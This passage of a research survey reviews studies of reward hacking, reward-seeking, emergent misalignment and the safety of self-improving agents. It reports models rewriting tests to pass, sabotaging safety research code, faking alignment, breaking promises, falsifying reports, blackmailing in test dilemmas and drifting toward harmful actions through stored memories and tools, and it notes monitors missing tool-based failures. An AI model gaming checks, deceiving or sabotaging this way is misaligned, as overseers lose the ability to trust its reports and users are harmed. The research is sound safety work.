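Here p_agt(τ) is the path's probability under a mixture of policies that pursue various goals, and p_dev(τ) is its probability under a mixture of policies that pursue none. If the inequality holds on average and the agent earns little reward, it has pursued the wrong goal. The researchers did this calculation in a small grid world, but it is impractical for most agents. People instead have to guess which simpler goal an agent may have learned and design a test that distinguishes it from the intended one.

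Examining an agent's predictions of reward is not enough to determine which goal it has learned, because the part that predicts reward can learn something different from the part that chooses moves. In the CoinRun agent, the critic, which predicted reward, had learned to value a particular location, while the actor, which chose moves, had learned to move right.

### Misconduct that spreads from reward hacking

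In CoinRun the reward was correct but did not distinguish between two goals. Reward hacking adds another danger, because the reward favours behaviour that the designers did not want. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model that learns to cheat on coding tasks also behaves badly elsewhere.

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or through further training on synthetic documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in real Anthropic coding environments that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One way to cheat was to end the program early with a signal that made the tests appear to have passed.

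The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious people, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims, although training had not rewarded these other behaviors. When the researchers had it work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

Standard safety training, which rewarded good responses to chat-style prompts, fixed the model's behaviour in conversations but not in tasks where it acted as an agent. Three other measures worked better:

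- Preventing the model from cheating also prevented the wider misconduct.
- More varied safety training improved its conduct outside ordinary conversations.
- Inoculation prompting told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%.

The success of inoculation prompting suggests that the spread of misconduct depends on whether the model takes cheating to be against the rules. Rewarding an exploit reinforces rule-breaking if the prompt forbids the exploit, but if the prompt permits it, the model is rewarded for acting within its instructions. The experiment shows that misconduct can spread this way but not how often it does in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the cheating methods and chose the vulnerable environments.

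Inoculation prompting also leaves the cheating in place. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that the cheating can still generalise in undesirable ways. They interpret the spread of misconduct as a sign that a model has come to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task.

### Serving the grader or serving people

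A reward-seeking model uses what it has learned about its grader, meaning its verifier or judging model, to decide what to do. This is different from reward hacking, and Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each combination:

| | Reasons about what earns reward | Does not reason about reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits a flaw | Writes the expected test answers into its program because this will score well | A simulated boat spins in circles because this happened to earn points in training |
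| Does the task as intended | Avoids the same trick because the grader would probably catch it | Simply writes a working program |

The two examples in the bottom row look the same from the outside. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about their graders. Apollo Research is an organisation that tests AI models for signs of misaligned goals. The method works as follows:

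1. Write several thousand synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite.
2. Train a copy of the model on these documents.
3. Train another copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and compare their code.

Suppose the first set of documents describes a grader that prefers single quotation marks and users who prefer double ones, and the second set reverses these preferences. A model that serves its grader will use single marks with the first set and double marks with the second, while a model that serves users will do the opposite. The documents describe only these preferences, never how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to copy from them.

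The two preferences must conflict for the check to show which goal the model has learned. An early experiment used documents about only one authority at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. Similarly, a model that serves users might adopt the grader's preference because it assumes that users share it.

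Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but capable models may recognise this as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

The size of the effect is a difference in log-odds:

Δ = logit R(grader prefers f, users prefer the opposite) − logit R(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer f)

R is the share of attempts with feature f, and logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive Δ means the model's behavior agrees with the grader. Log-odds are useful when a feature is very common or very rare, because R then can't rise or fall much further.

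The researchers first tried the method on three copies of an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that copy, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

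The researchers then tested four checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more often at the late checkpoint than at the early one, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to anything in the documents. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed in the other two.

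The choice of quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers also tested the model on a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete its coding task. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference (points) |
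|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The difference grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The late checkpoint also responded much more strongly than the early one in another test, where the agent could avoid a penalty by falsifying reports to a regulator.

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents. Documents saying that the grader rewards completion therefore changed the model's behavior little, but documents saying that it rewards honesty made the model keep its promise. For the same reason, a model could appear honest on an honesty test if it expected a grader to score its answers.

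Reward hacking seems to strengthen the tendency to follow the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks until they learned to rewrite the test files. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to both models and measured how far their coding style followed the grader. The average effect on short Python tasks rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention rewriting test files, so Redwood's training had apparently taught the models something broader than that.

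The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training is limited to one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. It also depends on the documents changing only the intended beliefs. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear, perhaps because Olmo had not become a reward-seeker or because the documents did not affect its behaviour strongly enough. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times, and they warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

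### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If the o3 result is typical, something in reinforcement learning must make reward-seeking more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A trait is any feature of a model's attempts, such as politeness or reasoning about the grader.

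*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a related approach, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If an update multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor w and then rescales the total to 100%, the average level of a trait z changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where w̄ is the average of w, and Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which is positive if attempts with the trait tend to have a higher w.

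Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 20% of attempts and succeeds in 75% of these, compared with 50% of the others. An update doubles the weight w of each success and leaves the weight of each failure at 1. The average w is 1.75 for attempts with this trait and 1.55 overall. The covariance between w and the trait is 0.2 × (1.75 − 1.55) = 0.04, so the trait's frequency rises by 0.04 / 1.55, or about 2.6 percentage points.

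A trait spreads if it tends to occur in good attempts, even if it does not cause their success. This is the hitchhiking in the paper's title. In the paper's simulations of repeated GRPO updates, traits became more common when they were positively correlated with reward and less common when they were negatively correlated, and the equation closely matched these changes. A trait that never appeared could not spread, however useful it might have been.

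Under the framework, more varied training environments should favor general strategies, because updates add up across environments. A trick that works in one environment is reinforced only by training there, while a strategy that works everywhere is reinforced by all of the training. With a fixed amount of computation, adding environments therefore reduces the training that reinforces each local trick, but not the training that reinforces the general strategy.

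Suppose that in each environment, the model initially uses a general strategy one thousandth as often as that environment's local trick. Both always succeed, and each of 1,000 updates makes successful strategies 1% more likely relative to failing ones.

| Environments | Updates that favour each local trick | Updates that favour the general strategy | Final ratio of general strategy to local trick |
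|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 7.7 |

With ten environments, the strategy that was almost absent at the start ends up well ahead. One such strategy is working out what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL* explores the same idea in a separate toy model, where enough variety could make reward-seeking dominate even if it started out very rare.

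The example assumes that the general strategy carries over completely from one environment to another and that local tricks do not carry over at all. It also does not show that the general strategy must be reward-seeking, since reading the instructions carefully and doing what they ask works in many environments too. Reward-seeking has an advantage over following instructions only if it is easier to learn or if graders sometimes reward something other than the intended result.

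So far, experiments support the mathematics better than they support the prediction about reward-seeking. Apollo Research reports that it has verified its framework on several training pipelines and models, and the Price equation also describes changes in simulations. But an equation can describe how a trait spreads without establishing which trait will become dominant in a large model. Establishing that would require training runs with equal computation and different numbers of environments, followed by a test like Højmark and colleagues'. Their o3 checkpoints differ in the amount of training, so they cannot isolate the effect of variety in the environments.

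The prediction is compatible with CoinRun, where variety corrected the agent's goal, and with the advice to train on varied domains so that skills transfer. Variety can remove many narrow wrong goals and still leave reward-seeking. Moving the coin worked because it made running to the end a poor way to earn reward. No change of environment can make reward-seeking a poor way to earn reward, since a model that correctly predicts the grader will score well in every environment.

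### Good conduct can transfer too

Training can also spread good conduct beyond the situations it covers. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases on average. The researchers, at Anthropic, gave the model further training on different sets of examples:

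| Training examples | Approximate amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI in similar dilemmas avoids misconduct | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1% or less |

Examples of the right action had only a modest effect, even though they closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons for the action worked much better. The advice examples were the most efficient, although the AI in them only advised someone and had no decision of its own to make. The quality of these examples mattered a lot. The rate rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave).

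A low score on the test did not guarantee good conduct elsewhere. Training on examples like the test lowered the score without improving the model's results in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did better in those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on examples like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

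Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, but that training used tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it. Their tests cover only some kinds of misconduct, and most experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

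Earlier training can determine what a model learns from good examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how they were supposed to behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values. As in CoinRun, the same rewarded behaviour was compatible with more than one goal, and the documents influenced which one the model learned.

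Good conduct learned through reinforcement learning can also generalize. Researchers at OpenAI rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios and found broad improvements on alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results by training an open OpenAI model with 20 billion weights for 100 steps of GRPO. The model improved in areas that the training had left out and became harder to corrupt with requests to play a bad character. The effect was much weaker in other models, perhaps because the training data were not good enough for them or they had less room to improve.

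### When the agent writes its own tasks

People chose the tasks or environments in nearly all of these experiments, so applying the results to agents that generate their own requires further assumptions.

The remedy for CoinRun requires some training tasks that separate the intended goal from the simpler one. A difficulty reward might encourage the proposer to create such tasks, because an agent that always runs right would fail some levels with a moved coin. But the proposer would first have to generate a level with a moved coin. A proposer that shares the solver's wrong goal may, like the one with a planted false belief, fail to propose tasks that expose the error. If it also writes the scoring rule, it might reward reaching the end of the level rather than collecting the coin.

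The results on reward hacking assume that the agent encounters flawed tasks and can exploit them. Such flaws are likely in systems like SPADE, where a model writes the scoring rules. It is less clear whether exploiting a flaw in a self-generated task would lead the agent to misbehave on other tasks. Results on inoculation prompting suggest that this depends on whether the model has reason to see the exploit as forbidden, and a self-generated task may not include instructions about that.

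Højmark and colleagues' results depend on the model having a notion of its grader that is separate from its notion of what people want. A large language model can learn about graders from its training text, but a small network that plays a single game cannot. In Absolute Zero, Python scores the answers, so satisfying the grader is the same as solving the puzzle if the puzzle is sound. With majority voting or self-grading, the model is its own grader, so documents about an outside grader would test the wrong belief.

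Training a model on its own rewards can produce unpredictably different characters, even from the same starting model and questions. In a toy experiment in Zhong's *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (2026), a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion weights answered questions, mostly about itself, and gave each answer a reward from 0 to 9. Zhong repeated the training 60 times from the same starting model, with the same questions in the same order. Some of the resulting models claimed to have feelings, some wrote nonsense, and at least one praised its own answer as worth full marks. People supplied the questions, so the experiment does not test self-generated tasks.

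The prediction about variety assumes that many generated tasks amount to many environments. R-Zero's reworded questions show that this is not always true. A proposer that keeps inventing new kinds of task would make the agent more likely to learn general skills, but by the same argument it could also make reward-seeking more likely.

Kutasov and colleagues' results apply here only if good conduct survives long training on tasks that nobody has checked. Their reinforcement learning rewarded good conduct directly, while most self-generated puzzles would neither reward nor punish it.

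All these experiments changed a model's weights. An agent that edits only its harness starts with its fixed model's goals, but a saved note such as "the tests check only the first case" could still direct it toward satisfying the grader. Developers can test either kind of agent with tasks like the moved coin, in which the intended goal and a likely substitute require different actions. These tasks must stay out of training, and developers should run them on several saved versions of the agent, since o3's reward-seeking became clear only when the researchers compared early and late checkpoints.

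## Keeping an agent safe through repeated updates

Every update changes the agent slightly, so a safety test on one version is only weak evidence about the next. Misevolution is a decline in an agent's safety caused by its own self-improvement, and it can happen without an attacker or harmful training examples. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looks for it in four parts of an agent: its weights, memory, tools, and workflow (the sequence of steps that calls the model and combines its answers).

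### Four routes to misevolution

To test how updating a model's weights affects safety, the researchers compared published self-trained models with their starting versions. Four Qwen models that had practised only on Absolute Zero's Python puzzles responded safely to fewer harmful requests than before. When the researchers reran the training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually. SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

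These comparisons do not isolate the effect of self-generated tasks, because the study has no comparison models trained on human-written puzzles and earlier research had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. Brief safety training afterwards raised one Absolute Zero model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before Absolute Zero training.

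The Absolute Zero paper reports a more dramatic sign of trouble. In one chain of reasoning, a Llama model with 8 billion weights wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The paper mentions several worrying passages from this model, but not how often they appeared or whether the model wrote similar ones before training. A language model can produce such a sentence by echoing science fiction, so one example is a reason to investigate but not evidence of a hostile goal.

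The memory and workflow tests left the weights fixed. In the memory test, a coding agent called SE-Agent wrote down strategies during three rounds of fixing software bugs. In the workflow test, a system called AFlow spent 20 rounds searching for a better workflow for programming problems. Shao and colleagues then asked both systems for malicious code.

| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | After, with a safety reminder |
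|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent's memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| SE-Agent's memory | Wrote harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow's workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow's workflow | Wrote harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

AFlow's final workflow generated three answers and selected one. The selection step favoured detailed answers, so it could choose working malicious code over a harmless simulation, even though the workflow looked harmless.

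A single experience can also change an agent's behaviour abruptly. In a customer service simulation, an agent with memory behaved consistently for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed.

In a test of tools, agents worked through 25 pairs of similar tasks. An agent might write a tool that unpacks archive files, then use it on an archive crafted to write files outside the chosen folder. Averaged over eight models, the second task ended unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In another test, agents were asked to build tools from copies of popular software projects that contained hidden malicious code. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of these projects, or 69.0% when prompted to assess their safety first.

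Skills carry a similar risk. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) found that an agent can complete a task in an unsafe way and then save that method as a reusable skill. The paper recommends safeguards at every stage, from writing a skill to reusing it.

### Tests on newer models

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models. Each of the 40 memory cases consists of past actions, the feedback they received, and a new request. In one case from the earlier study, a medical agent offered only reassurance and breathing exercises to a person with a gunshot wound, because this approach had worked well before. The table gives the average share of unsafe responses across the 11 models.

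| Scenario | No memory | With memory | With memory and a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any of these conditions, so a memory does not always make an agent less safe. Because the researchers designed the past experiences themselves, the results measure how easily a misleading pattern affects a model, not how often an agent would pick up such a pattern in ordinary use.

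In the tool tests, the 11 models reused a tool unsafely in 24% to 56% of cases and accepted malicious projects in 82% to 95%. Liu and colleagues report that both rates were zero before self-improvement, but this is true by definition, because an agent without stored tools cannot reuse one. A fairer baseline would be an agent that writes a new tool for each task, since it might make the same mistakes. Safety reminders helped some models far more than others, cutting Gemini 3 Pro's acceptance of malicious projects from 95% to under 3% but Kimi K2's only from 88% to 87%.

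The same report includes a case in which self-modification did no harm. Agents built on OpenClaw spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could rewrite the file that held their core instructions. The researchers gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tested each on 30 web pages with hidden malicious instructions. Successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 on the most vulnerable model and by one to three on the others. Many popular Moltbook posts discussed security, which may be why the rewritten instructions were more cautious.

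### SEABench and the question of cause

A self-improving agent may do harm because of something it stored, a fault already in its model, or chance. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by running a second agent that starts out identical but cannot update itself. Both agents work as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to her email, calendar, finances and health records.

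The benchmark has 48 sequences of tasks. In the first half of a sequence, one agent can update its instructions, its memory or its tools and skills, while its weights stay fixed. The researchers then turn updating off and give both agents safety tests, all of which an agent can complete without doing anything unsafe. A failure counts against self-improvement only if three conditions hold:

1. The self-improving agent behaves unsafely.
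2. The paired agent behaves safely on the same test.
3. A judging model traces the failure to a stored update, with a score of at least 4 out of 5.

In one sequence, an agent based on Grok 4.3 made it a permanent rule to include complete insurance identifiers in all administrative work. The user later asked for a casual message telling a friend that she might be late for dinner. The agent added her insurance numbers, bank account number and balance, while the paired agent stayed within safe limits. The example is not clear-cut, because the user's request had asked for insurance and banking details.

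Across three models, the self-improving agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the paired agents failed none. The self-improving agents also completed more of the tasks, 47.2% compared with 35.7%. The paired agents had no failures because of how Das and colleagues built the tests. They chose initial tests that the paired agent had passed, then rewrote them up to five times in search of cases where only the self-improving agent failed. The results therefore show that harmful updates exist, but not how common they are.

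A wider comparison includes every version of the tests that the search produced. The self-improving agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the paired agents in 833 (24%), which means that many failures had nothing to do with self-improvement. In 514 cases only the self-improving agent failed, compared with 242 in which only the paired agent did, a difference too large to be chance. The 8-point gap may still exaggerate the risk in ordinary use, because the search was designed to find tests that would produce it.

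With this pairing, researchers can attribute harm only to the updates as a whole. To tell whether a particular note or tool caused it, they would have to compare the agent with a copy that lacked only that item.

Tools and skills led to failures in 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for instructions and 37.1% for memory. One agent, for example, wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. Such faults are also harder to catch by reading the agent's reasoning, which can look harmless while the fault is in the tool's code. A monitor reading Kimi K2.5's reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures due to instructions or memory but only 55% of those due to tools.

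### A saved permission that becomes unsafe

After detecting a failure, a system must also stop running the faulty version, and whether it does depends on its rules for choosing versions. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies these rules using small programs that decide whether an agent may take an action. A language model rewrites the programs to make them cheaper, while the model's weights stay fixed.

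Suppose that before each protected action, a program must confirm that an access token, a kind of digital pass, still grants permission. A full check takes 12 units of work, the action takes 1, and reading the token's version number takes 1. The original program runs a full check every time, so ten permitted requests take 130 units. A rewritten program saves the first result, reads the version number on each request, and runs another full check only when that number changes. If it doesn't change, ten requests take 32 units. The rewritten program passes every test.

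Then the service introduces delegated permission, so a token can depend on a grant held by someone else. Withdrawing that grant cancels the permission without changing the token's version number.

| Situation at the next request | Permission | Version number | Original program | Rewritten program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | Valid | Same | Checks and acts | Acts on the saved answer |
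| The token itself loses permission | Invalid | New | Checks and refuses | Checks and refuses |
| The grant behind the token ends | Invalid | Same | Checks and refuses | Acts without permission |

The rewritten program was correct under the old rules. It became unsafe because the version number no longer reflected everything that permission depended on.

In the experiment, three models optimised programs for four generations before the researchers introduced a new rule of this kind, along with tests for it. Of the 24 programs from GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 became unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended instead to leave permitted work undone. Qwen3 Coder's programs remained correct, as did all the original programs.

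### Old scores that protect unsafe programs

Systems such as HyperAgents keep an archive of versions with their scores. If the system never updates the scores, a version that did well under old rules can outrank a correct one. Zhang and colleagues tested this with components of two existing search systems, producing 48 histories of successive edits. With old scores, the system kept choosing an unsafe program in 22 of the 48, although each of those archives contained a correct one.

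In one history, a program from the third edit had a stored score of 0.108 but scored zero under the new rules. Correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits were available, yet the system kept choosing the one from the third edit up to the hundredth edit. When the researchers refreshed the scores, it immediately switched to the program from the thirteenth edit, before anyone had written new code.

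The next table compares the two approaches after 60 edits. By then, the original tests had expanded to cover the new rule. The new combinations mixed events in ways the system had never used for scoring.

| Result, out of 48 histories | Old scores | Refreshed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on the original tests | 22 | 0 |
| Fully correct on the original tests | 7 | 48 |
| Unsafe on new combinations | 25 | 3 |
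| Fully correct on new combinations | 6 | 43 |

Refreshed scores are only as reliable as the tests that produce them. One of the three remaining unsafe programs saved a separate answer for each request but only one version number for all of them. After permissions changed, checking request A updated the shared number, which made the outdated answer for request B look current.

All 22 persistent failures came from GPT-5.6 Sol's programs, but the same problem occurred with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a task using Casbin, a real program for enforcing access rules. In 12 of 24 histories on that task, unsafe programs were kept because of old scores.

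### Deciding what to run and what to edit

The comparisons in the study support the following procedure:

1. When the rules change, update the tests and retest the saved versions.
2. Run a version only if it passes the current tests, which should cover permitted work as well as forbidden actions.
3. If the current version and all proposed replacements fail, restore a saved version that passes.
4. If no saved version passes, pause the agent until one does.
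5. Choose separately which version to edit next.

Retesting protects users only if it includes the version about to run. In 72 histories, retesting only the version that the model would edit left 22 unsafe programs running at the end, the same number as with no retesting. Retesting only the version about to run left no unsafe programs on the original tests and two on new combinations. Retesting both versions left none in either case.

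The system also needs to retest a saved version before restoring it. Zhang and colleagues took from each history the latest program that had passed all the old tests. Of these 72 programs, 20 were unsafe under the new rules.

Some systems keep the current version whenever every proposal fails, even if the current version has failed too. To measure the effect, the researchers gave two models the same 42 faulty programs to repair. In 14 attempts, the faulty program and both proposed repairs failed. Keeping the current version left an unsafe program running in all 14, while restoring the original made all 14 safe. The rules did not change during this comparison.

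In another 24 histories, a new requirement made every saved program fail, including the original, so there was no passing version to restore. The editing model found a repair within one generation in 23 of these histories and within two in the other. In that history, pausing kept the unsafe program from running while the search continued, but it also stopped all work during that time.

The best version to run may not be the best one to edit. Three weaker models, starting from the same 42 faulty programs, left 14 unsafe after six generations when they edited the faulty code, but only one when they edited the original. The choice hardly mattered for stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired all 42 either way, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 left one unsafe when it edited the faulty code and none when it edited the original.

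Checking only an agent's final version can miss unsafe behaviour in earlier ones. In one set of 66 histories, all of Sonnet's final programs were correct, but 39 histories included an unsafe version that the system had selected to run. Developers therefore need a record of what ran at each stage.

### The cost of checking

Safety checks reduced the savings from optimisation but did not remove them. Three models edited 288 programs over 12 generations, and the researchers compared the final running costs with the original ones.

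| Method | Fully correct at the end, of 288 | Running cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the current version, with full tests only from generation 4 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Edit the original, with full tests only from generation 4 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Block unauthorised actions as the program runs | 253 | 47.9% |
| Restore a version that passes current tests | 288 | 43.5% |
| Use full tests from the start | 288 | 43.4% |

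Blocking forbidden actions prevented unauthorised effects, but 35 programs still failed to do all their permitted work. The largest saving coincided with the most errors, so part of it came from skipping checks that the programs should have made.

These savings exclude testing, which costs more than optimisation saves if each version handles only one batch of work. With 100 batches per version, the total cost over all 12 generations, including testing, was about 35% below the original's when the system restored passing versions and 37% below when it ran full tests from the start. With 10,000 batches, the savings were about 38% and 40%.

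### Beyond small programs

The authorisation study began with correct programs, and its rules were precise enough for a computer to check. The same team found no clear effect in a more natural setting, where agents served airline and retail customers. When a customer had withdrawn permission, agents proposed an unauthorised change in 16 of 168 cases before optimising how they handled the conversation, and in 14 of 168 afterwards.

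The results also do not settle what happens when an agent's weights change. Developers can save and restore weights, and Shao and colleagues recommend a tested way to return any self-improving agent to a version already shown to be safe. But an update to the weights can affect behaviour on every task, so a limited set of tests is more likely to miss a problem than it would be for a short program. Also, no original language model is known to behave correctly in every situation. If the same model judges the agent's safety, an update may change the judge as well.

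*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists evaluation under a changing judge and incomplete recovery as open problems. For example, restoring old weights would not remove a harmful lesson from the agent's memory or skill library. The survey also calls for continued testing after a correction, because a failure can return. This happened even with Zhang and colleagues' small programs. In one history, the program selected using current tests was correct at edit 20, unsafe at edit 63, correct again at edit 68 and unsafe at edit 93. The code was different each time, so a new edit had brought the failure back.
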